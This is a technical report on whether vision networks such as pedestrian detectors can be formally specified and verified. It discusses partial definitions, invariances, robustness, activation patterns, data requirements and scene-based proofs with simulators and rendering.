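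The rewards and probabilities define the whole table in a short form that an expert can read and object to. The exact versions that an aircraft could use are much longer. The decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues come to about 1.5 million lines of code, and they checked the code by running it on every entry in the tables. For a task like this, people can audit one form of the definition and run another, which could be a network.

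No one knows whether "pedestrian" has a short definition, and the size of today's detectors isn't enough to tell. Katz and colleagues use a toy network as an illustration, with one input, two ReLU neurons and one output. Its formula takes several lines to write out, but its output always equals its input, so "y = x" defines the same function. A detector with millions of weights might also have a much shorter equivalent, and there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job.

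David Marr, who studied human and computer vision, drew a relevant distinction between two types of theory in *Artificial Intelligence* (Marr 1977). A problem has a Type 1 theory if one can state what has to be computed, and why, separately from any method of computing it. His example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves. Its theory is settled, and several quite different algorithms compute it. Other problems have only a Type 2 theory, in which many processes act at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description". His candidate was predicting how a protein folds, because a great many small forces act on it and almost any of them may be decisive at some moment.

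If recognising pedestrians has only a Type 2 theory, the shortest definition is roughly the whole recognition process written out. Writing D would then be the same job as building the detector, and D would be about as hard to audit as the detector. The argument is most convincing in this case. If there is a Type 1 theory, people might be able to write and check a compact D, but they would still need an algorithm that runs fast enough, and training a network might be the best way to get one.

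Marr suspected that separating a figure from its background has no Type 1 theory, because he thought it depends on many separate facts about how matter holds together, which we have to "sort out one by one". Recognising a pedestrian against a cluttered street is probably no simpler. But he warned that we can never be quite sure that a Type 1 theory doesn't exist. Failing to find a compact theory doesn't rule one out, and a large, clumsy program that works may have a simple theory hidden in it. He also described the two types as the ends of a spectrum.

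Marr's distinction doesn't correspond exactly to length, either. Exhaustive search is a short program that could in principle play perfect chess, but Marr didn't think it captured what is interesting about the problem. So a definition of "pedestrian" could fit on a page and still leave readers unable to tell whether it was right.

### Programs that people wrote without a definition

The lack of a formal definition also doesn't show that learning is necessary. Programmers wrote the Chrome browser by hand even though, as Galois points out, it has no formal specification. Galois goes further and claims that no precise and coherent specification can be written for most systems.

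PDF is a more telling example because it has a well-maintained published standard. Many PDF files break the standard in small ways. Users tend to blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it a little differently. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois could classify some files as good and some as malicious, but it had no way to classify most of them. The company spent several years on a formal specification of PDF for a US defence research project. By its own account, the specification doesn't match what real readers do or set out what they should do.

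Each reader's source code completely defines how that reader treats every file, but only in the empty sense in which N defines the class that a network recognises. Two readers can display the same faulty file differently, and each is correct by its own code.

The half of the dilemma about missing definitions therefore isn't specific to machine learning. Without a specification of what a browser should do, nobody can prove a handwritten browser fully correct either. Pedestrian detection differs because programmers don't know how to write a good enough procedure for it, or even a basic one to build on. The programmers who wrote a PDF reader knew, step by step, how to draw a page from a well-formed file, and they could add a rule for each kind of faulty file as it turned up.

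## Partial definitions: necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and invariances

The argument applies only if D labels every possible image. Engineers can avoid the dilemma by defining only the cases they are sure about, proving that the network classifies those correctly, and letting it learn the rest from examples.

Salay and Czarnecki recommend this approach for cars because even a partial definition, unlike a training set, covers images that no camera has taken yet. It also lets engineers leave borderline cases undecided, such as the head and shoulder behind a parked van. D would have to settle these cases even if people disagreed about them.

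### Ruling images in and out

Salay and Czarnecki call their sufficient condition Ped1 and their necessary condition Ped2. Ped1 requires legs, arms, a torso, a head and a standing posture. It isn't necessary, because a pedestrian may be sitting in a wheelchair, be missing an arm, or have their head behind a branch. Ped2 limits height to eight feet, which isn't sufficient because most things under eight feet tall are not people.

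The two conditions act as an inner and an outer boundary. The network must output "yes" for everything inside the inner boundary (where Ped1 holds) and "no" for everything beyond the outer one (where Ped2 fails). Between the boundaries either output is allowed, and learning determines which one the network gives.

| What the image shows | Ped1 | Ped2 | Required label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult standing in full view | holds | holds | yes |
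| Wheelchair user with one arm out of sight | fails | holds | either |
| Fire hydrant | fails | holds | either |
| Lamp post 20 feet tall | fails | fails | no |

These two conditions leave much for the network to learn. A network could satisfy both and still label every fire hydrant a pedestrian.

A ten-foot statue of a standing man meets Ped1 but fails Ped2, so the network would have to output both "yes" and "no", which is impossible. Salay and Czarnecki say that each condition holds "with high likelihood", but a verifier needs conditions without exceptions. Adding "under eight feet tall" to Ped1 removes the contradiction, although a life-size statue or a shop mannequin would still meet it. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that rules about context could help, for example that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window. Ped2 isn't strictly true either, since Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record,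 stood 8 feet 11 inches. A partial definition can therefore be wrong, just as a complete one can, but its mistakes are easier to find because people can read and question each condition separately.

### Labels that must stay the same

Engineers can also require that certain changes to an image leave its label alone. For a change g, the classifier F is invariant under g if

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I.

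Salay and Czarnecki give the example of moving the whole picture one pixel to the right. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian, so the label should stay the same. Their other examples are changes in lighting, season, clutter and snow. Enough fog can hide a person from anyone, so engineers can set the limit for such changes by measuring human performance. A detector that draws boxes needs a slightly more general rule, called an equivariance, which requires the box to move one pixel to the right when the picture does.

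An invariance such as the shift is attractive because we can state it in terms of pixels, without mentioning pedestrians. It can also make other conditions much stronger. In the 3 by 3 example, where V is the class of images with a full vertical line, the sufficient condition "the left column is all black" and the necessary condition "at least three pixels are black" together fixed 110 labels and left 402 open. We can now add the requirement that the label stay the same when the image shifts one pixel to the right, with the right-hand column wrapping around to the left.

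An image with a full middle or right column is a shifted copy of an image with a full left column, so it must also get the label "yes". The sufficient condition alone covered only 64 images, but with the invariance it covers all 169 images in V. The necessary condition still rules out 46, which leaves 297 open. Shifted copies among those 297 must share a label. They form 97 groups of three copies each, plus 6 images that look the same after a shift, so there are 103 independent choices. The number of permitted classifiers falls from 2^402 to 2^103.

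This works because the toy images wrap round at the edge, which photographs don't do. Suppose instead that each shift removes the right-hand column and adds a black column on the left. After 1,920 shifts, any image 1,920 pixels wide is completely black. The label must stay the same at every shift, so every image must have the same label as the black one. Taken literally, the invariance is then satisfied by only two classifiers, "always yes" and "always no".

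The obvious fix is to require the invariance only while the pedestrian stays in the picture, but this condition uses the word "pedestrian", which nobody can define. One could instead require it only when the column of pixels that the shift removes is already black, so that the shift loses no information. That version is exact and harmless, but it applies to very few photographs.

### The strongest partial specification

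Salay and Czarnecki proposed in 2018 that, for learned components, ISO 26262 should replace the complete specification with the strongest partial specification the engineers can write and a set of data requirements. By "strongest" they mean that it leaves as little as possible for machine learning to define.

In the toy example, one can measure the strength of a specification by counting the classifiers that satisfy it. There are 2^512 without any specification, 2^402 with the two conditions, 2^103 with the invariance added, and 1 with V itself. Every condition that engineers add reduces what the network has to learn, but only a complete definition leaves nothing to learn, so the argument that a definition makes learning pointless applies only to a complete one. Engineers are nowhere near a complete definition of a pedestrian. They also cannot tell when they have written the strongest specification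 they could, because somebody may always think of another condition.

Salay and Czarnecki describe uses for a partial specification at every stage of development. Before training, engineers can use it to check the data, since an image labelled "pedestrian" whose only object is twelve feet tall probably has the wrong label. They can also make new training images by adding snow to existing ones and keeping the labels. They can choose a type of network that has the required invariance built in, at least roughly, as convolutional networks do for shifts. During training, they can add a penalty to the loss whenever the network breaks a condition. Afterwards, they can use a verifier to try to prove that the trained network never breaks it.

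On the road, a monitor can compare the network's answers with the conditions and put the car into a safe state if they disagree. Alternatively, an ordinary program can decide the cases that the conditions settle and pass only the others to the network. If the network reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car can also fall back on the necessary condition and treat any object under eight feet tall as a pedestrian. This would be far too cautious as a general rule, but Salay and Czarnecki consider it reasonable for doubtful cases.

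This approach accepts the dilemma's point about missing definitions, that without D nobody will prove the network fully correct. Engineers still get a network they needed, along with a proof about it whose usefulness depends on the conditions.

### The network that always answers "no"

A necessary condition restricts only the images that the network labels "yes", so a network that labels every image "no" meets every necessary condition. It also meets every invariance, because its label never changes. A verifier that checked only these two kinds of condition would find no fault with a pedestrian detector that misses every pedestrian.

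A single sufficient condition excludes a network that always answers "no", provided that at least one image meets the condition. Ped1, for example, requires the network to answer "yes" to an adult standing in full view. A network that always answers "yes" meets Ped1 but breaks Ped2 when shown a lamp post. Engineers who want their proofs to exclude both networks therefore need necessary conditions as well as sufficient ones.

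But a network could still comply with both conditions by answering "yes" when Ped1 holds and "no" otherwise. It would miss every wheelchair user, everyone bending to tie a shoelace, and everyone whose legs are behind a car. Neither a proof based on Ped1 and Ped2 nor a monitor using the same conditions on the road would detect these errors.

A defender of partial definitions can fairly reply that engineers wouldn't rely on the proofs alone, but would also test a network on labelled images, where the lazy one would do badly. The proofs cover the cases that the conditions settle, and the tests provide statistical evidence about the rest. But people in unusual postures are then protected only by the statistical evidence, which is weaker than a proof. That evidence may also be limited, since, as Salay and Czarnecki note, the cases that matter most for safety are often rare and training sets can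 underrepresent them.

### What counts as a leg

Ped1 excludes the network that always answers "no", but only if someone can tell which images satisfy it. This is the grounding problem again, since "leg" and "torso" are as undefined over pixels as "pedestrian". The dictionary definition of a pedestrian failed similarly, because it only explained words with other words. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) points out that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness, and that the weakness is worst where machine learning is most useful, because the words there are furthest from the data.

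The problem affects some conditions more than others. Ped2 is easy to ground, because a car can find an object and measure its height with laser sensors and geometry. Ped1 is hard to ground, because the car has to recognise body parts to apply it. Unfortunately, the network that always answers "no" meets Ped2, and the condition that excludes it is Ped1.

Some researchers get around this by taking the meaning of "leg" from the network itself. A network that has learned to find people has often learned to respond to limbs and heads along the way, and one can train a small extra classifier to read those responses from its inner layers. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks* (2022) uses this method to check the rule "Heads and limbs belong to a person". For a position p in the image, the rule is

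IsBodyPart(p) → there is a position q such that IsPerson(q) and CloseBy(p, q).

The value of IsPerson comes from the detector's output, and the values for arms, legs and heads come from its inner layers. If the inner layers respond to an arm but the output indicates no person nearby, the detector has violated the rule and quite possibly missed a person.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose using such rules to search for a network's mistakes in *Attack logics, not outputs*. Their examples are a sufficient condition for stop signs (anything red and octagonal is a stop sign) and a necessary one (every stop sign is octagonal). To get a value for "octagonal", they attach a linear classifier to an inner layer and train it on a set of labelled images, which can be small, leaving the network's weights unchanged.

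All these values are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, so the rule needs a version of logic that works with degrees. One common version takes "A and B" to be the smaller of the two values and "not A" to be 1 minus A. Suppose the network gives 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.3 for stop sign. An object breaks the rule if it is red, octagonal and not a stop sign. Here that has the value min(0.9, 0.8, 0.7) = 0.7, so the rule holds to degree 0.3. A search program can then make tiny changes to the image that push this number towards 0.

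Researchers normally look for tiny changes that make the network give a wrong label. An attack on a rule can reveal a failure that this search would miss, such as an image that the network still labels "stop sign" although it no longer detects an octagon. A longer paper also called *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on several vision networks and on a task involving computer code. It reports that retraining on the images found this way made networks about as robust as standard retraining does, and reduced their reliance on misleading cues more.

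These methods make Ped1 usable, but they change what it means. A broken rule shows that the network's outputs are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. If the network detects red and an octagon but no stop sign, it may have missed a stop sign, or it may have detected red on a grey sign. A network's outputs can also be consistent with each other but wrong. If the network detects neither the wheelchair user nor her arms, it breaks no rule about arms. The method used by Dankworth and colleagues searches for violations, so finding none does not prove that there are none.

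### Robustness as a specification

Local robustness, the property on which most verification research concentrates, avoids words like "leg" altogether. For a labelled image x and a small tolerance ε, the requirement is that

F(x′) = the label of x, for every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel.

Each labelled image of a pedestrian, together with its near copies, then forms a small sufficient condition. Nobody has to define the class, because people supply the labels and the rest is arithmetic. According to *The CAISAR Platform*, the field favours the property because it remains well defined for images, where describing what the network should do is often impractical. In July 2026, *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* still used it as the standard example for image classification.

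*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) distinguishes domain-specific properties, which depend on what the data mean, from geometric properties such as local robustness. Its main example of a domain-specific property comes from ACAS Xu, not from vision.

Seshia and colleagues also describe a global version of robustness, which requires any two sufficiently similar images to produce similar outputs. If "similar outputs" means the same yes/no label, this requirement has the same flaw as the shift. Changing each pixel by at most 1 per step can turn any image into any other in at most 255 steps. The label cannot change at any step, so all images must have the same label. A more recent version, confidence-based robustness, allows the label to change where the network is close to undecided.

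Local robustness avoids this flaw by covering very little. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured how little on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. For one test image of a 1, the nearest training image differed by up to 0.53 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet changing that training image by at most 0.2 per pixel was enough to make the network label it 8. A verifier therefore could not prove the network correct on any region around the training image large enough to include the test image.

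Throughout the collection, any two images of the same digit were much further apart than 0.05, the largest tolerance in the 2021 competition for verification programs. Regions of that size around the training images contained none of the test images. One could prove the network robust around every training image without proving anything about how it classifies a newly written digit.

Geng and colleagues also state the argument this report examines, that writing a proper specification over the inputs by hand is "no easier than directly programming a solution". They therefore write the specification in terms of what happens inside the network.

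### Activation patterns

Each ReLU neuron is either active (its output is positive) or inactive (its output is 0). Images of the same digit tend to activate many of the same neurons and leave many of the same others inactive, even when their pixels differ a lot. Geng and colleagues collect these regularities into an activation pattern for each digit, using a threshold δ. The pattern for the digit 1 lists a neuron as active if it is active for at least a fraction δ of the training images of 1, and as inactive if it is active for at most a fraction 1 − δ of them. The pattern leaves out all other neurons. An image follows the pattern if every listed neuron is in its listed state.

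Lowering δ adds neurons to the lists, so the pattern becomes stricter and fewer images follow it. The table shows the effect on the test images. The figures for all digits are sums of the counts that Geng and colleagues give for each digit.

| δ | Images of 1 that follow the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Images that follow their own digit's pattern (of 10,000) | Matches with a wrong digit's pattern |
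|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 1.00 the patterns are so loose that an image can follow the patterns of two different digits at once. At δ = 0.99 a verifier proved that no image can do this. It also proved that the network labels every image that follows the pattern for 1 as a 1, however far the image is from any training example. This pattern covers 84% of the test images of 1, whereas the regions around training images covered none. Coverage is highest for the digit 1. It averages 78% over all ten digits and is 71% for the digit 8.

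Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern could serve, to some extent, as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. But it defines the conditions under which this particular network is sure to answer "1", not the digit itself. They acknowledge that some images that follow a pattern don't look like anything, and the proof covers those too. The pattern resembles the formula N, which describes everything a network does and which every network matches trivially. Unlike N, the pattern is not trivial, for two reasons. First, the proof can fail, as the proof that patterns don't overlap did at δ = 1.00. Second, people labelled the test images independently of the network, so the counts are evidence that the pattern for 1 is related to the digit. That evidence is statistical, and it comes from the same kind of testing that engineers would do without a proof.

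The method also works less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of objects and animals, no neuron was reliable enough to form a pattern at δ = 1.00. Geng and colleagues combined looser thresholds with a limit on how far each pixel could change. With the limit at 0.12 and δ at 0.90, they could verify 3 of 7 pictures, and they checked for only one wrong label per picture. Street scenes with pedestrians are much harder than the pictures in either collection.

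### Requirements for the data

The network learns whatever the conditions leave open from examples, so the choice of examples partly defines the class. Salay and Czarnecki therefore pair the partial specification with requirements for the data, which should cover the whole range of inputs and include more examples where a mistake would be more dangerous. Engineers can plan this with a method from ordinary software testing. They divide the inputs into groups that the software should treat alike, then sample every combination of groups and the boundaries between them.

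Gauerhof and colleagues give examples of such requirements for a pedestrian crossing. Images must be taken from a vehicle's point of view, with a similar camera in a similar position. They must include a sufficient range of distances, weather, lighting, partly hidden pedestrians and images degraded by known system faults, without underrepresenting any group. The box around each pedestrian must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger in any direction than necessary.

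Delseny and colleagues, who include engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railways, go further and treat the data set as part of the specification. They say it may sometimes be the only specification, and would then have to meet the usual standards for specifications, including completeness. A data set is complete only if it represents the conditions in which the system will work, but nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose make-up is unknown. They think the problem is manageable for a set of nearly 90,000 mammograms, which all show the same part of the body under controlled conditions and differ mainly in known ways, such as the patient's age. They call a similar approach futile for recognising objects in video, unless engineers severely restrict where and when the system may operate. Engineers can still detect some of the images that are unlike anything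 in the training data.

The group could not agree on how strictly to require representative data. One proposal was to require it only for the final test. Critics answered that engineers would then discover weak training data late, and that the process would lose a layer of checking.

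## Definitions over physical scenes instead of images

Gauerhof and colleagues wrote data requirements for a pedestrian crossing that cover distances, weather, lighting and partly hidden people. These are facts about the street and the camera rather than pixels, and people find it much easier to describe a street exactly than an array of numbers. "A person 1.8 metres tall stands 20 metres ahead, with the left half of the body behind a van" is nearly precise enough for a program to draw. A definition of "pedestrian" might therefore be easier to write if it described the scene in front of the camera rather than the image.

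### Stating correctness from the scene

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, worked out a specification of this kind. It has three ingredients:

- S is the set of scenes that the network has to deal with.
- g is the observation process. For each scene s, g(s) is the set of images that a camera could record of it.
- λ is the truth function. For each scene s, λ(s) is the correct output.

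Together they determine the set of correct labels for an image x:

f̂(x) = { λ(s) : s is in S and x is in g(s) }.

The set f̂(x) contains the correct label of every scene that could have produced the image x. An image is feasible if at least one scene in S can produce it. A classifier f is correct if, for every feasible image x, f(x) agrees with every label in f̂(x).

Suppose the camera faces either a person 1.8 metres tall or a half-size photograph of that person, at a distance of 10 to 40 metres. The truth function gives "yes" for the person and "no" for the photograph. Suppose also that the image records only the figure's height in pixels, which is 1,000 times its real height divided by its distance. The person appears between 45 and 180 pixels tall, and the photograph between 22.5 and 90.

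| Height in the image | Scenes that could produce it | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pixels | person at 15 m | yes |
| 30 pixels | photograph at 30 m | no |
| 60 pixels | person at 30 m, or photograph at 15 m | yes and no |
| 200 pixels | none | none (not feasible) |

The last column can be filled in without looking at an image. The scene determines both the image and the label, so one can require that f(x) = λ(s) for every scene s in S and every image x in g(s). This requirement covers all feasible images, even though there may be far too many to list, but it doesn't provide a rule for labelling an image when the scene is unknown. Rendering programs routinely use geometry and optics to produce an image from a scene. Labelling a given image requires the inverse, recovering the scene from the pixels. Yang and Rinard note that f̂, the function the network is meant to approximate, generally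 can't be computed directly.

Describing the scene also makes some awkward cases easier to define. A coat at noon and the same coat at dusk produce very different pixel values, but in a scene description they are one coat under two light settings. For the person behind the parked van, a program could render the scene with and without the person and count the pixels that differ. λ could then be "yes" if at least 200 differ. People may disagree about the number 200, but the rule is exact. A car can't apply this rule because it can't take the same picture without the pedestrian.

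The scene-based definition is a serious reply to the argument because λ takes the scene as input, and the scene is what the car is trying to determine. The classifier F_D needed only the camera image.

### Running the definition backwards

A defender of the argument can turn the scene-based definition into a formula over pixels: "there is a scene s in S such that λ(s) is yes and x is in g(s)". If S is finite and a program can render each scene, a computer can evaluate this formula by rendering all the scenes and comparing the results with x. That procedure takes an image and returns a label, so it is a classifier that required no training.

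Classifying an image by rendering every possible scene would be far too slow. If ten numbers describe a scene and each can take 100 values, there are 100^10 = 10^20 scenes. At a millisecond per rendering, trying them all takes 10^17 seconds, or about 3 billion years, for a single camera frame. Girard-Satabin and colleagues expect a realistic driving simulator to have far more parameters, thousands or even millions. Even with a definition, there would still be a reason to train a network, as with the ACAS Xu table, though the obstacle here is time rather than memory.

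The figure of 3 billion years applies only to the crudest method. A better program could start from a rough guess and adjust the scene until the rendering matched the image. Nobody has proved that a fast and reliable method of this kind is impossible, but anyone who wrote one by hand would have solved the perception problem without learning.

A verifier has to cover the same 10^20 scenes, but it has two advantages over a program that labels images by searching. It runs once, before the car is sold, so it can take weeks, whereas the search would have to finish within a fraction of a second for every frame. It can also handle a range of similar scenes in one calculation. The practical value of the scene-based definition depends on how much these advantages help the verifier.

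### One image with two correct labels

In the example above, a figure 60 pixels tall has two correct labels. A life-size photograph mounted on a board is a harder case, because in suitable light it can produce the same image as the person at any distance. If S includes both the person and the photograph, the same array of pixels can come from a scene where the answer is "yes" and from one where it is "no". Any formula over pixels, however long, gives that array one answer, so it is wrong about one of the scenes and can't define the class of scenes that contain a person.

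This refutes the assumption that "contains a pedestrian", understood physically, must correspond to some formula D over pixels. But it doesn't give learned detectors any advantage, because a network also has to give each image one answer. Yang and Rinard measure a network's error at x against whichever correct label is furthest from its output. When "yes" and "no" are both correct, every output counts as an error, so no network can meet the specification.

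The defender can therefore switch to a slightly different class, the images that a pedestrian *could* have produced. Once S and g are fixed, membership in this class depends only on the pixels, so D exists again. A car that used this class would also brake for posters of pedestrians, but that usually does less harm than hitting a person, so this may even be the better class for a car.

Engineers could also leave life-size photographs out of S, but then the proof would not cover streets that have them. Or they could give the network several frames, because the images of a flat board and a solid body change differently as the car approaches. A checker with a laser scanner could tell the two apart even when the detector cannot.

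### A proof for every image of a simple road

Yang and Rinard also wrote a program, Tiler, that proves networks correct against scene-based specifications. They tried it on a network that estimates a camera's position on a road. The road is flat and straight, with a line down the middle and one along each side, under a black sky. The camera's height is fixed at about one metre, and only its sideways offset from the centre line and its viewing angle vary. The offset ranges from −40 to 40 units of about 5 centimetres each, and the angle from −60 to 60 degrees. The images are greyscale and measure 32 by 32 pixels. The correct output for each image is the camera's offset and angle in that scene.

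Tiler works in five steps.

1. It divides the scenes into small rectangles, or tiles, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees. There are 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 of them.
2. For each tile it notes the range of correct answers. For the offset, call the ends of this range l and u.
3. It works out how bright or dark each pixel can become as the camera moves within the tile, by tracing which part of the road the pixel can show. These ranges define a box of images. The box contains every image that the tile can produce, and also some that no camera could record.
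4. It finds the smallest and largest outputs, l′ and u′, that the network can give for any image in the box. This takes two optimisation problems for the offset and two for the angle, or four per tile.
5. It calculates the largest possible error, max(u′ − l, u − l′).

For example, if a tile's true offsets run from 10.0 to 10.1 and the network's outputs for its box run from 9.8 to 10.4, the error is at most max(10.4 − 10.0, 10.1 − 9.8) = 0.4.

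Solving the 3.84 million optimisation problems took about 15 hours on 40 processors. The observed errors in the table come from images that Yang and Rinard rendered at sample points within each tile.

| | Offset | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Range covered | 80 units | 120° |
| Guaranteed maximum error | 12.66 units (15.8% of the range) | 7.13° (5.9%) |
| Largest error observed | 9.12 units (11.4%) | 4.08° (3.4%) |

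The network's true worst error lies somewhere between the last two rows. A guarantee of 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres, is poor for steering a car, but for 99% of the scenes the guaranteed error is below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres. The guaranteed errors are larger than the observed ones partly because the boxes contain extra images, and partly because of the width of the tiles, which would give even a perfect network an error bound of 0.1. Smaller tiles reduce both effects, but very small ones increase the running time.

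Tiler's guarantee covers every image the simulated camera can take of this road, whereas local robustness covers only near copies of labelled examples.

The method doesn't extend to scenes with many parameters. Ten parameters with 100 divisions each would require 10^20 tiles, and on the simple road each tile took about two seconds of processor time. Yang and Rinard expect the method to suit problems where a few numbers describe the scene and the observation process can be modelled precisely.

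The defender can also point out that Tiler's boxes would make a position estimator without any training. Given an image, a program could find the boxes that contain it and read off their offsets and angles. With 960,000 boxes and 1,024 pixels, this takes at most about a billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in roughly a second. Yang and Rinard call such a search straightforward, although they suggest it as a way to check whether the guarantee applies to a given image. The estimator would sometimes return several positions, because boxes can overlap, and it would be too slow for a moving car. But it shows that when a scene has few enough parameters for a verifier to cover it tile by tile, a program can probably search those tiles as well.

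### Putting the simulator inside the proof

Girard-Satabin and colleagues, whose framework is called CAMUS, reached a similar specification from the direction of driving simulators. Car makers already use simulators to produce training and test images, and a simulator needs settings that state how many pedestrians there are and where they stand. CAMUS treats the simulator as the function g and asks for proofs of the form

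for every setting s in S: Φ(s, f(g(s))).

The property Φ can mention pedestrians because s lists them.

One proposal is to split the driving network f into two parts. The perception part, p, recovers the settings s from the image g(s), and the reasoning part, r, uses them to decide what to do. Ideally, p(g(s)) = s for every s. In practice, it is enough for p(g(s)) to be close to s, or for p to recover only the settings that matter, such as the number and positions of the pedestrians. The inputs to r then have a meaning, as they do in ACAS Xu, and researchers already know how to state safety properties for such inputs. A company could prove p correct once and prove r correct separately for each country's traffic rules.

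To carry this out, a verifier needs both the network and the simulator as formulas. Girard-Satabin and colleagues wrote a tool that translates networks into a standard logical language, but left the translation of simulators to future work.

The experiment avoids the difficulty by using a trivial simulator that draws black-and-white images in which each white pixel is an obstacle. The bottom half of the image is a danger zone. The verifier has to check that the network always answers "change direction" when the zone contains a white pixel, and that it never does so otherwise. The abstract reports a successful proof, but the 2019 text defers the results to later versions.

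Even a successful proof would do little to test the argument. Every possible black-and-white image is feasible here, and "at least one pixel in the bottom half is white" is a complete definition over pixels. For a 4 by 4 image, it joins the eight pixels in the bottom half with "or". Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge that an obstacle can be formally characterised in this case. A programmer could run the definition directly, so the network is unnecessary, as the argument implies.

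### Learning the camera

When a rendering program is too complicated to turn into a formula, one can train a network to imitate it. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, did this for a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They collected 10,000 images in a driving simulator, reduced them to black-and-white pictures of 16 by 16 pixels, and trained a second network, the decoder, to draw the picture for any given distance and angle. They then joined the two networks so that the verifier could check whether the estimated distance is always close to the distance given to the decoder.

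They divided the scenes into 400 cells and required the estimate to be within 25 centimetres. The verifier proved this for 218 cells, found a counterexample in 56, and reached no conclusion for the other 126. The run took 208 hours. Each counterexample came with its distance and angle, so engineers could tell where the network fails without inspecting images.

In another experiment, some lane markings had a gap. The decoder learned an extra input that controls the gap's width, which nobody had specified as a setting. With a looser tolerance of 50 centimetres, the verifier proved 89 of 242 cells, found counterexamples in 88, and left 65 undecided.

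The specification used to test a learned network now includes a learned component itself, as Serrano and colleagues acknowledge when they describe their result as correctness "modulo the learned decoder". But the decoder only learns how scenes look. The correct answer is still the distance that the simulator recorded, so what counts as a lane marking and how far away it is don't depend on the decoder. A bad decoder therefore leaves the standard of correctness unchanged but makes the proof apply to the wrong images, which can still be serious. On a common measure of similarity, where identical images score 1, the decoder's images scored 0.823 against the originals. The decoder was also trained on the same images as the network under test, so anything missing from those images was probably missing from what both learned.

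Another weakness of the extra input for the gap is that its values have no stated physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell from a proof for the range −0.1 to 0.1 how wide a gap the network can tolerate. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses this by giving its image generator only inputs that stand for physical quantities, such as the lighting, so that a range of inputs corresponds to a range of conditions. The generator also consists of operations that verifiers handle well. It reproduced unseen frames more faithfully than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters.

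They tested their verification method on a simulated car that has to brake for an obstacle. The property they checked concerns the behaviour of the whole car, not the labels. On the greyscale version, which used an older generator, an earlier verifier had left 38% of the starting conditions undecided. The new method settled all of them, either by proving the car safe or by finding a crash. On the colour version, which used their own generator, it settled more than 80%.

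### Proofs about photorealistic scenes

Since 2025, researchers have also proved properties of networks over scenes that look like photographs. *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from a scene reconstructed from ordinary pictures. It represents the scene either as a cloud of up to a million soft coloured blobs, called Gaussian splats, or as a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that gives the colour and density at each point in space. For a continuous range of camera positions, the program computes the darkest and brightest value that each pixel can take. A verifier then checks a network on every image whose pixels lie within these limits, much as Tiler does with its boxes.

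In one experiment, they took a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes and moved a simulated camera in a full circle around an aeroplane, a car or a truck. They divided the circle into 62,832 intervals. For the aeroplane, 40 metres away, each interval covers about 4 millimetres of camera movement. The table gives the results for the scenes made of splats.

| Object | Intervals where sampled images got the right label | Intervals proved correct | Running time |
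|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19.0 hours |
| Car | 96.3% | 76.7% | 14.7 hours |
| Truck | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16.1 hours |

They also tested whether an object detector keeps reporting a box with high confidence as the camera moves. They proved that it does for 42% to 80% of the intervals, depending on the scene.

The proofs cover fewer intervals than the samples suggest because the bounds are loose. Ji and colleagues bound each pixel separately and ignore the connections between neighbouring pixels, so the verifier must also consider combinations of colours that no camera could see. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of the method, in a paper also titled *Abstract Rendering*, on a toy bulldozer with a camera shift of 10 centimetres. The average gap between a pixel's lower and upper bounds was 0.85, compared with 0.31 in sampled images, on a scale where black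 and white are 1.73 apart.

The researchers didn't need to define "aeroplane", because they put an aeroplane in the scene and so knew the correct label for every camera position. Each scene gives a partial definition in the form of a sufficient condition. For example, any image of this aeroplane from these positions must be labelled "aeroplane". Such a condition can cover views that differ in nearly every pixel, which local robustness cannot do. But it concerns only one aeroplane, and a network that always answered "aeroplane" would score 100% on it. That network would fail on the scenes with the car and the truck.

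### Whose pedestrians the proof is about

Girard-Satabin and colleagues remark that setting the parameters for a simulated pedestrian specifies what a pedestrian is "according to the inner workings" of the simulator. In practice, someone gives the simulator a set of human figures and labels each one a pedestrian, so the truth function only has to read the label. A child in a dinosaur costume or a man carrying a wardrobe counts as a pedestrian if the set includes such a figure. Otherwise, the specification doesn't cover them.

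The defender can fairly say that this is a list of examples, not the complete definition the argument was about. But it is a much better list than a set of labelled photographs. Each figure stands for all the images it can produce at any distance, in any light and behind any obstacle that the simulator allows. Gaps in the list are also easier to discuss, because a road-safety expert who knows nothing about pixels can look through the figures and ask why none of them uses a wheelchair. Moving the definition from images to scenes removes the difficulty about pixels, but the word "pedestrian" is still as vague as before.

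The simulator's range limits the proof in other ways too. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which the camera of a partly self-driving car failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. Testers would probably not have thought of this combination. A proof over a simulator with adjustable truck colours and skies would have covered it, because a proof covers every combination of settings, including those nobody thought of. But if the simulator's sky had a fixed brightness, the proof would not have covered it.

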